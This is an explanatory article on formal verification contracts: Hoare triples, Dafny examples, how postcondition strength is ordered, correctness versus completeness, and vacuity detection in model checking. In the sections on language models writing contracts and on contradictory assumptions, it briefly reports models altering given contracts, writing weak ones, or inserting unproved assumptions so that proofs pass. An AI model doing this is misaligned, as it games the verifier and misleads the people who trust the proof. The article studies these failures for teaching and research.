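# Weak, vacuous and over-restrictive postconditions, and how their strength is measured

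## What a contract is and what a verifier proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. It reasons about the program's text and covers every input at once, whereas testing runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. Verification checks a program against contracts, also called specifications. A contract describes a method, which is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and produces outputs. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs before anyone calls the method, and the postcondition states what the method guarantees about its outputs when it returns. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that code meets its contract on every input the precondition allows.

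Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library in this way. Such a proof is only as good as the contract someone wrote for it. The contract may be so weak that faulty programs satisfy it, or so strict that correct programs don't. Research on contract strength studies how these failures arise, how to detect them and how to measure them.

### The Hoare triple

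The standard notation dates from 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined a precondition, a program and a postcondition in one formula. Textbooks now write it {P} M {Q}: if P is true before the program M runs, Q is true after it. (Hoare wrote P{Q}R, with the program in the middle under the letter Q.)

A Hoare triple guarantees its postcondition only if the program finishes. Hoare's first worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proved that at the end x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. He called this a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. When y = 0, the loop subtracts zero forever, so there is no final state to check and the triple still holds. Modern verifiers usually prove termination as well, so the same program in *Case studies of development of verified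 programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (Faria and Abreu, 2023) has the precondition that the divisor is greater than zero.

### A sorting method, clause by clause

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method below sorts an array of integers. It is the insertion sort that Faria and Abreu verified, written as a single method with some variables renamed.

```
predicate isSorted(list: seq<int>) {
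  forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |list| ==> list[p] <= list[q]
}

method sort(a: array<int>)
  requires true
  modifies a
  ensures isSorted(a[..])
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
{
  for done := 0 to a.Length
    invariant isSorted(a[..done])
    invariant multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
  {
    var pos := done;
    while pos > 0 && a[pos-1] > a[pos]
      invariant multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
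      invariant forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q <= done && q != pos ==> a[p] <= a[q]
    {
      a[pos-1], a[pos] := a[pos], a[pos-1];
      pos := pos - 1;
    }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition. Here it is `true`, so any array will do; Faria and Abreu leave the line out, as Dafny programmers normally would. The `modifies` line lets the method change the contents of `a`. The two `ensures` lines together form the postcondition. The first specifies that the array is in ascending order when the method returns. The predicate `isSorted` defines this to mean that, for any position p before position q, the element at p is at most the element at q. The second specifies that the array holds the same elements as before, each the same number of times. A multiset is a collection that ignores order and counts repeats, and `old` refers to the contents at the moment of the call.

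The body, in braces, goes through the array and swaps each new element leftwards until the element to its left is no larger. The `invariant` lines are part of the body, not the contract. A loop invariant is a fact that is true when the loop starts and after every pass. The outer loop has two: the first `done` elements are in order, and the array has not gained or lost any elements. A programmer has to supply the invariants because the code does not fix how many passes the loop will make, and the verifier's proof must hold for any number.

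### From code to proof

The verifier turns code and contract into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. The outer loop of the sort produces several. Both invariants must hold before the first pass, which is easy to show because an empty stretch is in order. If they hold before a pass, they must hold after it. When `done` reaches the end of the array, they must imply the postcondition. The verifier must also show that every array access stays within bounds and that both loops end. Faria and Abreu's file, including test code, produced 90 obligations, which Dafny checked in about a second on a laptop.

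In general terms, as Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, set it out, the verifier must establish

P ⟹ wp(b, Q)

for a method with body b. Here wp(b, Q) is the weakest precondition: the least one has to assume about the starting state for b to finish with Q true. The solver (Dafny uses one named Z3) goes about this backwards. It searches for a counterexample, an assignment of values that makes the formula false. If it can show that there is none, the proof succeeds.

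A failed proof is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues give a routine meant to find the largest element of an array, whose loop stops one step too early. The verifier reported only that a postcondition might not hold. The solver had a counterexample with 11,800 elements, which the researchers' tool reduced to the two-element array [0, 1], for which the routine returns 0. Here the code was wrong, but the same message can also mean that the contract is wrong, that the programmer has left out a hint the solver needs, or that the problem is beyond the solver. Missing hints are common. In a transcript from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a language model works on another Dafny sort, one that repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element to the end of a result. The verifier could not prove that the result stays in order, although this follows from an invariant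 the model had already written, and the model next proposed adding an assertion inside the loop to connect the two.

### Callers see the contract, never the body

Verifiers check one method at a time. When Dafny checks a method that calls `sort`, it relies on the contract of `sort` and ignores the body. This modular reasoning keeps large proofs manageable. Hoare noted in 1969 that an engineer can replace any subroutine with another that meets the same contract without invalidating the proof of the larger program. The replacement may still behave differently from the original wherever the contract allows it.

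Dafny's beginner's guide defines a method `Abs` that computes the absolute value of an integer, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. A second method calls `Abs(3)` and asserts that the result is 3. The program does return 3 when run, but the verifier rightly rejects the assertion, because a body that always returns 0 would also satisfy the contract. The guide then adds clauses until only the absolute value satisfies the contract.

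So a few lines of calling code can test the contract without being run. Faria and Abreu wrote such a test for their sort, which sorts 9, 4, 6, 3, 8 and asserts that the array is then 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The assertion follows from the two `ensures` clauses together, but it would not follow without the multiset clause, because five zeros are also in ascending order.

### What a proof establishes and what it leaves open

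A successful proof shows that the code meets its contract on every allowed input. In symbols, if M meets the contract (P, Q), then Q(x, M(x)) is true for every input x that satisfies P (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, *DafnyCert*, 2026). The result also depends on the compiler and hardware working correctly, which Huang and colleagues mention as one reason tests are still useful alongside proofs.

A proof does not show whether the contract matches what its author wanted. In an example from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every 2 and return 1, 3, 4. A programmer can write a precise contract for either reading and prove that the code satisfies it, but only the person who asked can say which was meant. Lahiri concludes that the user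 is the only arbiter of a contract's correctness, and regards checking contracts as the central bottleneck.

To judge contracts in bulk, researchers compare them with a reference implementation, a program they assume is correct and use as a stand-in for the user. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) supplies one for each of 189 programming tasks, together with a trusted contract and a set of tests. A reference implementation still reflects one person's reading of the task, so one that keeps a single 2 will count against a contract written for the other reading.

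### Demanding too much and demanding too little

Suppose the correct sort stays the same and only its postcondition changes. If `isSorted` uses `<` instead of `<=`, the elements must strictly increase, and no method can sort 3, 3 without breaking the second `ensures` clause, which requires the array to keep the same elements. The proof fails with an error message, and somebody has to find out why. If `<=` is restored and the second clause is deleted instead, the proof succeeds, but so would the proof of a method that overwrites the whole array with zeros. *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017) gives a similar example, a bubble sort whose contract first covers only order and later adds the clause about the elements.

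The asymmetry is built into the logic. One of Hoare's rules of consequence runs: if {P} M {Q} holds and Q implies Q′, then {P} M {Q′} holds too. Anyone may therefore replace a postcondition with something it implies, as often as they like, and never lose the proof. At the end of that road lies `ensures true`, which every program that terminates will satisfy. (What exactly makes one postcondition stronger than another needs more careful definitions.)

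A postcondition can always be weakened without breaking the method's own proof, whereas a precondition can always be made stricter, by Hoare's companion rule. A verifier checking the method therefore won't report a precondition that demands too much of the inputs. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract that a language model wrote for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition excludes characters such as + and ~, which the method handles correctly. The postcondition covers only lowercase input, and even then it requires only that the result be a capital letter, not necessarily the matching one. The verifier accepted the contract without errors.

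An overly strong postcondition causes a verification error, but the error looks the same as one caused by a missing hint, so an engineer may well look in the wrong place. A weak postcondition can still come to light when a caller needs the missing fact, as with `Abs(3)`, but the outermost contract of a system has no caller to reveal the gap. For example, the contract of IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers disabled the part that filters out repeated requests, and the damaged system still verified.

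### When language models write the contract

Language models now write contracts as well as code, which makes errors that the verifier doesn't report a more pressing problem. A developer who writes a contract by hand at least has the intended behaviour in mind. A model that revises a contract until the verifier accepts it gets feedback on postconditions that are too strong but none on those that are too weak. As Lahiri points out, people also review less and less of what models produce, so these errors go unnoticed for longer. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 contracts for Java methods that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models, and 22.7% had no postcondition.

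How much damage a weak contract can do depends on who wrote what.

In the setting of Misu and colleagues, the model is given code and has to write a contract that describes it. The code is fixed, so any mistake the model makes is in the contract, and the easy way to get a proof is to claim little. If the code has a bug, a contract that closely fits the code will specify the buggy behavior as correct.

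When the contract is given, the model writes the code and the hints for the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) found success rates for this task of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 26.8% in Lean (a proof assistant). Newer models do far better on short tasks. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 worked from contracts that people had prepared, with a tool that feeds the verifier's error messages back to the model. It got 91 of 100 programs through the verifier in C, and all 100 in each of Java, Rust and Python. A verified program is then exactly as trustworthy as its contract, provided the model has not changed the contract, which models sometimes do.

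When a model writes both the contract and the code, the contract is no longer a fixed standard for judging the code. Qian and colleagues gave four models requirements in plain language and had each model write a contract and then code to meet it. They checked whether the verifier accepted the code and whether the contract implied every item on a list of obligations that people had drawn up beforehand. On average, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% verified against a contract that covered the whole requirement. Repairing failed proofs did little to improve the contracts. With DeepSeek V3.2 on the C tasks, a repair loop raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number whose contract also covered the whole requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

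Better contracts could even reduce the number of programs that verify. When Qian and colleagues made Kimi-K2.7-Code write fuller contracts for the Rust tasks, the average share of obligations covered rose from about 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. They think fuller contracts are harder to prove, and that some may have become needlessly complicated or too strict. Either way, anyone who picks models or methods by how often their programs verify will tend to pick those that write weaker contracts. Ye and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark by requiring a proof against the trusted contract instead of the model's own, but outside a benchmark there is usually no trusted contract.

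## What makes one postcondition stronger than another

A postcondition relates inputs to outputs, so it divides all possible input-output pairs into those it accepts and those it rejects. For example, the second `ensures` clause of the Dafny sort requires the array to keep the same elements. It accepts the input [3, 1] with the output [1, 3], and also with the output [3, 1], because it doesn't constrain order. It rejects the input [3, 1] with the output [0, 0].

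### Implication as an order

A postcondition P is stronger than a postcondition Q if Q accepts every input-output pair that P accepts:

P(x, y) ⟹ Q(x, y) for every input x and output y.

A postcondition is at least as strong as any postcondition it implies, and Hoare's rule of consequence uses this same implication. Two postconditions that imply each other accept the same pairs of inputs and outputs and differ only in wording. For example, MIT's *Reading 5* (2026), from the notes for a software construction course, gives three wordings of a contract for a function that tests whether one string begins with another. One requires that the prefix plus some suffix equal the full string, and another requires that the first characters match. Because the same contract can be written in many ways, *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 420 postcondition-writing tasks from real Python and Java projects,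 does not judge a postcondition by how closely its text resembles a trusted one.

One example can be enough to show that a postcondition is weaker than it should be. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models write Verus contracts, one problem called for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers not both be even. Every correct pair passes that check, but so do 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

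Many pairs of postconditions cannot be ranked by strength because neither implies the other, so implication is only a partial order. For the input [1, 0], "the output is in ascending order" accepts the output [0, 0] but rejects [1, 0], while "the output is a rearrangement of the input" accepts [1, 0] but rejects [0, 0]. Joining the two clauses with "and" gives a postcondition stronger than both.

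The weakest postcondition is `true`, which accepts every pair, and the strongest is `false`, which accepts none. No program that returns can meet `false`, so a stronger postcondition is not necessarily better.

### Counting on a small sort

On a small enough domain, one can count the input-output pairs that a postcondition accepts. Suppose the inputs are the four two-element lists over 0 and 1, and the possible outputs are the seven lists over 0 and 1 with at most two elements: [], [0], [1], [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. That makes 28 pairs. The only right output for each input is its elements in ascending order, so 4 pairs are right and 24 are wrong.

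| Postcondition | Outputs accepted for [1, 0] | Wrong pairs rejected (of 24) | Right pairs accepted (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| sorted | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| sorted and same length | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| a rearrangement of the input | 2 | 22 | 4 |
| sorted and a rearrangement of the input | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| the same, and the first element stays first | 0 | 24 | 3 |

"Sorted" rules out few wrong outputs. Only [1, 0] of the seven outputs is out of order, and it is wrong for all four inputs, so the count is 4. Requiring the same length also rules out [], [0] and [1] for every input, which raises the count to 16. Each input still has two wrong outputs left. For the input [1, 0] they are [0, 0] and [1, 1], which have the right length and order but the wrong elements. The rearrangement clause rules these out.

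The extra clause in the last row is a mistake someone might make by copying a condition from another method. For the input [1, 0], the only sorted rearrangement is [0, 1], which starts with 0, but the extra clause requires the output to start with 1. No output satisfies the whole postcondition, so no sorting program can meet the contract.

Implication doesn't rank the rearrangement clause against "sorted", but the rearrangement clause alone rejects 22 wrong pairs and "sorted" only 4. Counting rejected pairs makes any two postconditions comparable, but the result depends on which outputs are in the pool. If outputs may have up to three elements, there are 15 of them and 56 wrong pairs. "Sorted" then rejects 20 of the 56, so its share rises from 17% to 36%, and the share for "sorted and same length" rises from 67% to 86%, although the contracts and their order by implication are unchanged.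 Mutation scores, which rate a contract by the share of deliberately altered programs it rejects, depend on their pool in the same way.

### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible

Silva and colleagues define strength without any pool, by looking at what a contract accepts for each input. Write A(x) for the set of accepted outputs, that is, all y for which the postcondition Q(x, y) holds. Outputs here include any state the method may change, so for the Dafny sort y is the final content of the array. A contract is then

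- strong if the precondition allows at least one input and A(x) has exactly one element for every allowed x;
- weak if A(x) has more than one element for some allowed x;
- vacuous if the precondition allows no input at all;
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some allowed x.

In the table, "sorted and a rearrangement of the input" is strong, the row below it is infeasible, and the first four are weak. A contract that accepts two outputs for one input and none for another is both weak and infeasible. Silva and colleagues assume throughout that methods are deterministic. If one program could return different outputs for the same input, two different outputs would no longer show that two different programs meet the contract.

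Their definition of "vacuous" is narrower than most. Under it, `ensures true` is weak rather than vacuous as long as the precondition allows some input. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls both a precondition that is always false and a postcondition that is always true vacuous.

The definition is also coarse. Both `true` and "sorted and same length" count as weak, although `true` rejects none of the wrong pairs and "sorted and same length" rejects two thirds of them. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, raises the same objection to judging a contract only by whether it is equivalent to a trusted one, because an empty contract and a nearly complete one would both fail.

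No feasible contract on the same inputs is stronger than a strong contract. Each A(x) has a single element, so removing an output from any of them leaves an input without one. The small sorting example, with all four inputs allowed, has 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 strong contracts, one for each way of assigning an output to every input. No two are comparable in strength, and exactly one describes sorting.

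### When the preconditions differ

When the preconditions also differ, the comparison has to cover the whole contract. A contract with precondition P and postcondition Q accepts a pair (x, y) if P(x) ⟹ Q(x, y), so it accepts every output for an input that doesn't satisfy P. A stricter precondition with the same postcondition therefore gives a weaker contract.

MIT's notes give the rule for comparing two contracts. The stronger contract has a precondition that is the same or weaker, and its postcondition is the same or stronger on all inputs that the other contract allows. A programmer can then put the stronger contract in place of the weaker one without disturbing any caller. The notes apply this to a method that looks up a value in an array and returns an index:

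| Contract | The value must occur | The method returns |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one | exactly once | an index where the value is |
| any index | at least once | an index where the value is |
| first index | at least once | the lowest index where the value is |
| can be missing | (no condition) | an index where the value is, or −1 if there is none |

"Any index" is stronger than "exactly one" because it covers more inputs, and "first index" is stronger than "any index" because it accepts fewer outputs. Neither "first index" nor "can be missing" is stronger than the other, because "can be missing" also covers arrays that lack the value but doesn't require the lowest index. One program in the notes searches from the front and returns the array's length if it finds nothing, so it meets "first index" but fails "can be missing". Another searches from the back and returns −1 if it finds nothing,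 so it meets "can be missing" but fails "first index".

A contract can be stronger than another and still be weak under the four-way definition. "Exactly one" is strong because it allows only arrays that contain the value once, so each has one matching index. "Any index" is stronger than "exactly one" but weak, because it also allows arrays such as [5, 3, 5], for which it accepts both 0 and 2 as the position of 5. "Stronger" compares two contracts, while the four-way definition classifies a single contract using only the inputs it allows. Somebody could therefore make a contract pass as strong by excluding the awkward inputs.

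Preconditions also complicate automatic comparison. Wang and colleagues compare a model's contract (P, Q) with a trusted contract (P₀, Q₀) by having Verus try to prove four implications. P₀ ⟹ P and Q ⟹ Q₀ together make the model's contract at least as strong as the trusted one, and the two converses make it at least as weak. The implications between postconditions range over all inputs, including those the preconditions exclude. Suppose both contracts require x ≥ 0, and one promises y = x and the other y = |x|. The contracts are equivalent, but the proof fails because y = x doesn't imply y = |x| when x is −1. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation because a failed implication then points to one clause, whereas a comparison restricted to the allowed inputs wouldn't isolate the clause.

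### Strength is a property of the contract alone

The definitions of the order and of A(x) do not refer to a program's intended behaviour. Silva and colleagues call strength defined this way intrinsic, and contrast it with extrinsic labels, which record whether a contract captures the behaviour specified in a task description. Judging that fit requires the description or a substitute, such as a reference implementation. Strength and fit can diverge widely, as two kinds of contract show.

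One kind of postcondition allows exactly one output for each input, but not always the right one. In the small sorting example, "the input in descending order" is strong because it accepts one output for every input, but it accepts only 2 of the 4 correct pairs for an ascending sort. Silva and colleagues found a real case in Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of Dafny methods whose contracts people had labelled by hand. An annotator had labelled one contract weak, but a proof showed that it accepts exactly one output per input. The annotator was right that the contract didn't fit the task, because the behaviour it specified was not the one in the task description, but the contract was strong.

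Some weak postconditions allow several answers because several are right. If the task is to return the index of any match, a postcondition that accepts any matching index is weak, but it is exactly what the task requires. Requiring the first matching index would be stronger, but it would reject a correct program that searches from the back. MIT's notes call the weaker contract underdetermined and recommend the freedom it gives, since the implementer may change the search method later and callers know that they cannot rely on a particular index.

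A contract is often weak on both counts. Lahiri examines a GPT-4 contract for a method that returns the elements common to two arrays. It requires the result to have no repeats and every element of the result to occur in both arrays. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right outputs are [4, 5] and [5, 4], because the task leaves the order open. The contract also accepts [4], [5] and the empty list, because no clause requires the result to include all the common elements. Changing one `==>` to `<==>` rules out these three outputs. The contract is still weak after the change, since it accepts two outputs, but both are correct.

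A finding of weakness therefore counts against a contract only when the task has one right answer for each input, a condition Silva and colleagues state explicitly. Sorting integers meets this condition, so if two programs satisfy the contract but return different results for the same input, the contract is too weak. The common-elements task allows more than one right answer, so somebody has to check the extra outputs.

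### Correct and complete

Let R be the set of input-output pairs that match the intention. A contract is correct if it accepts every pair in R, and complete if it accepts no pair outside R. In the counted example, "sorted" is correct but incomplete, and the contract that keeps the first element first is complete but incorrect. Neither property is enough alone, because `true` is always correct and `false` is always complete.

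Most papers treat correctness as yes or no and usually measure completeness as the share of wrong behaviours a postcondition rejects. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) measures both on Python functions, using a reference implementation and tests to represent what the programmer intended. In one example, the request to remove duplicates is ambiguous, and the programmer wanted 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 to become 1, 3, 4. GPT-4 wrote two postconditions for this request. One requires the input and output to have the same number of distinct values. The input has four and the right output has three, so this postcondition is incorrect. It would also accept 7, 8, 9, 10 as an output. The other requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. It is correct, as Endres and colleagues say,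 but it also accepts the empty list and 4, 4, 4, so it is far from complete.

Different papers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is to return a shortest list from a collection. Its contract requires the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3] it accepts [9]. Wang and colleagues call this contract complete but unsound, while by Lahiri's definitions it is sound but incomplete. In *SpecRL*, which trains language models to write Dafny contracts, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the terms as Lahiri does.

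| Source | Accepts everything right | Accepts nothing wrong | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues | correct | complete | a reference implementation, on tests |
| Lahiri | correct or sound | complete | test cases |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | sound | complete | the program itself |
| Ye and colleagues | complete | sound | a trusted contract |
| Wang and colleagues | complete | sound | a trusted contract |
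| *Verus-SpecGym* | complete | sound | human-written test cases |

The two groups use the terms in reverse because they think of contracts differently. Those who see a contract as a description of a program call it sound if everything the program does fits the description, while those who see it as a filter for programs call it sound if it rejects every wrong program. From here on, "correct" and "complete" have the meanings given at the start of this subsection.

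### The strongest postcondition

In theory, a program has a most complete contract, which Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten discussed in a 1990 book as the strongest postcondition. For a program S and a precondition P, it is the postcondition that holds after S and implies every other postcondition that holds after S. Leaving termination aside, the triple {P} S {Q} is true exactly when the strongest postcondition implies Q.

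One computes the strongest postcondition by working forwards through the code. Suppose x is greater than 4 and the program executes `x := x + 1`. The assignment rule uses n for the old value of x and gives the formula "there is some n with n > 4 and x = n + 1", which simplifies to x > 5. The postconditions x > 0 and x ≠ 3 are also true, and x > 5 implies both. In a sequence of statements, the result of each serves as the precondition of the next. Loops make the computation difficult because the formula would have to describe the state after any number of passes. Endres and colleagues name the strongest postcondition of the reference program as the ideal standard for measurement, but they don't use it because they consider it computationally intractable.

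The strongest postcondition is an ideal only if the program is correct. For a deterministic program M that always terminates, it accepts M(x) for each allowed input x and nothing else. It is strong by the four-way definition, but it accepts every output the program produces, whether or not anyone wanted that output. For example, if a maximum routine's loop stops one step early, its strongest postcondition for arrays of two or more elements requires the result to be the largest of all elements except the last, and the faulty routine satisfies it.

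Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their two measures assess how tightly a contract describes the implementation, not what its author intended. They use a Dafny method that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. A contract that requires a non-empty array and guarantees a result no smaller than any element is incomplete by their measure, since it accepts 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. It also excludes the empty array, which the code handles. Their complete contract adds that the result must be an element of a non-empty array, and −1 for an empty one. Anyone specifying a maximum would surely want the first addition. The second copies a choice made in the code, and whether callers should rely on it can't be determined from the code.

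A postcondition that faithfully copies the code's behaviour is useful for some purposes. Gannod (1998) used strongest postconditions to derive what he called as-built specifications from existing software whose owners had to preserve its behaviour. Because these specifications contained every incidental detail of the code, he then made them more abstract, step by step, to bring them closer to a design. Such a copy is useless for finding bugs, since a program never violates a summary of its own behaviour.

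A contract that copies the code also limits which implementations can replace the original. The strongest postcondition of the front-to-back search requires the lowest matching index, or the array's length when the value is absent. The back-to-front search differs on both points, although either program would work for a caller who needs any matching index and only searches for values that occur. Under the strongest postcondition, only a program that returns the same output for every allowed input can replace the original.

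## Vacuous contracts and how vacuity is detected

A vacuous contract holds for reasons unrelated to what the program does, so proving it gives no evidence about the code. At the opposite extreme, a program's strongest postcondition determines every output.

### Ways a contract can hold for no good reason

The postcondition may be missing, as it often is in contracts that language models write, or it may always be true. The sort contract below accepts any final contents of the array, because no array has a negative length.

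```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures a.Length >= 0
```

The precondition may exclude every input.

```
method Middle(lo: int, hi: int) returns (m: int)
  requires 0 < lo < hi <= 1
  ensures lo < m < hi
```

These bounds make sense for fractions, but `lo` and `hi` are integers, so `hi` would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible. The verifier therefore accepts any body for this method, even one that always returns 7. A call to the method would reveal the mistake, because the verifier would have to prove the precondition there and couldn't.

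An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a clause whose "if" part never holds is empty.

```
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r < 0 && r >= a.Length ==> a[r] == key
```

The author reversed both comparisons here. No number is both negative and at least the length of an array, so the clause puts no constraint on `r`. Dafny doesn't report that `a[r]` might be out of bounds, because it checks the index under the same impossible condition.

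A quantifier over an empty range goes wrong in the same way, because the range is the "if" part of an implication.

```
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < 1 ==> a[i] <= a[j]
```

The upper bound should be `a.Length`. When it is 1 instead, the range can't contain two different positions, so a clause meant to require ascending order holds for every array.

Assumptions can contradict each other. Verifiers let programmers state facts without proving them, as axioms, as `assume` statements or as contracts for code that nobody has written yet, and from a contradiction everything follows. (Language models sometimes insert such assumptions to get a proof through.) Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give a Dafny function that looks for a value strictly between two positions in a list. With shorter names it reads:

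```
function {:axiom} Find(s: seq<int>, key: int, lo: int, hi: int): (i: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |s| && 0 <= hi < |s|
  ensures lo < i < hi && s[i] == key
```

The function has no body, and `{:axiom}` makes Dafny assume its contract without proof. If a program searches for 47 in the list [42, 43] between positions 0 and 1, the contract guarantees an integer i with 0 < i < 1. No such integer exists, so Dafny will prove any assertion that follows. In Tomb and Joshi's program, it proves that the element at position i equals 45, a number that isn't in the list.

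Finally, the program may never return. The clause `decreases *` switches off Dafny's termination check.

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures isSorted(a[..])
  decreases *
{ while true decreases * { } }
```

After a loop, the verifier may assume that the loop's condition is false. If the condition is `true`, the verifier assumes that `true` is false, and any postcondition follows. The proof doesn't require the loop to terminate, which is also why Hoare's division program satisfies its triple when the divisor is zero.

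Unlike the other cases, the endless loop and the contradictory axiom make any contract verify, including a good one. A sensible clause can also be vacuous for a particular program. The clause `ensures found ==> a[r] == key` is reasonable for a search, but a program that always sets `found` to false satisfies it on every input without looking at the array. The first formal definition of vacuity, which came from model checking, dealt with this last form.

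### Antecedent failure

Model checking verifies systems with finitely many states, such as circuits and protocols. The system is represented as a graph in which each state records which signals are on, and arrows lead to the states that can come next. A model checker explores the graph to decide whether the system satisfies a formula of temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to ordinary logic. If the formula fails, the tool returns a counterexample, which is an execution that violates it. If the formula holds, most tools return nothing further, as Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi observed in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001).

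The stock example is "every request is eventually answered", written

AG(req ⟹ AF ack).

In the formula AG(request ⟹ AF answer), AG means "in every state the system can reach", and AF means "on every path from here, sooner or later". A system that never produces a request satisfies this formula, however it handles answers. Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 as antecedent failure. A formula AG(p ⟹ q) has antecedent failure on a given system if p is false in every reachable state.

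Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, turned this observation into a research topic in 1997. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote their experience that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's hardware projects, so it is little guide to how often program contracts are vacuous, but it does show that experienced engineers working on designs they knew quite regularly wrote formulas that held for the wrong reason.

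### Replacing a part of the formula

The IBM group later generalised antecedent failure to any part of a formula. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) gives their definition in two steps. A subformula ψ does not affect a formula φ in a system F if, whatever formula replaces ψ, F satisfies the result exactly when it satisfies φ. F satisfies φ vacuously if φ holds in F and some subformula of φ does not affect it.

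Checking the definition directly would take infinitely many replacements. Kupferman and Vardi proved that for a subformula that occurs only once, `true` and `false` are enough, and that if the formula holds, only one of them is needed, depending on the subformula's polarity. An occurrence is positive if it is under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. Since req ⟹ AF ack means "not req, or AF ack", AF ack is positive and req is negative. Strengthening a positive subformula makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and `false` is the strongest replacement. So if the system still satisfies the formula with `false` in that place, it would satisfy the formula with any replacement, and the subformula is irrelevant. For a negative subformula, the hardest replacement to satisfy is `true`.

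The model checker first confirms that the request formula, AG(req ⟹ AF ack), holds. It then checks two modified formulas. Replacing AF ack by `false` gives AG(req ⟹ false), which is equivalent to AG ¬req and means that no request ever occurs. Replacing req by `true` gives AG AF ack, which means that acknowledgments keep coming forever, whether or not there are requests. If either modified formula holds, the original formula holds vacuously.

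Three small systems show the possible results. The idle system has no requests and no answers. The clockwork system gives an answer on every second step, and requests may come at any time. The responsive system answers each request in the next step and gives no other answers.

| Formula | Idle | Clockwork | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG(req ⟹ AF ack) | holds | holds | holds |
| AG ¬req | holds | fails | fails |
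| AG AF ack | fails | holds | fails |

Answers don't affect whether the request formula holds in the idle system, and requests don't affect whether it holds in the clockwork system, so both systems satisfy it vacuously. Only the responsive system satisfies it non-vacuously.

The failures in the last column are also useful. When AG ¬req fails, the model checker returns a run in which a request occurs. The original formula holds on every run, so this one must also contain the answer. The IBM group called such a run an interesting witness. The counterexample to AG AF ack is a run in which, from some point on, there are no answers and, since the original formula holds, no requests either. An engineer who reads these runs may notice something odd about the system even though every original formula has passed.

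Vacuity defined in this way is about strength. The formula AG ¬req implies AG(req ⟹ AF ack), so the idle system satisfies a stronger formula than the one the engineer wrote. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and can be strengthened without failing.

A vacuous pass may not be a defect. The clockwork system may be what its designer wanted, as with a bus that serves every device in a fixed rotation. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues report from the literature that engineers do not regard all the vacuities found in practice as problems, and that some definitions need computationally intensive algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results that don't interest her. This seems to conflict with the IBM group's "always", although Ben-David belonged to both teams. Antecedent failure,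 which rarely looks deliberate, probably accounts for much of what the IBM group saw, whereas later definitions also flag cases like the rotating bus.

Some formulas are vacuous in every system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if it can be changed into a simpler, equivalent one, and shows that this is the same as vacuous satisfaction in all systems. An inherently vacuous contract need not be trivial as a whole. For example, a sort contract that requires ascending order, the same elements and a non-negative length is strong, but the length clause adds nothing, whatever the sorting program does.

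### Where the definitions disagree

The replacement test works well as long as the subformula occurs once. Gurfinkel and Chechik examine a formula in which p occurs twice:

AG((AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p)).

AX means "in every possible next state". The formula AX p ∨ AX ¬p requires all next states to agree on p, which means that the present state determines p's next value. The formula therefore depends on p. But replacing p with `true` makes the first half hold everywhere, and replacing it with `false` makes the second half hold everywhere, so the test with the two constants classifies p as irrelevant in every system.

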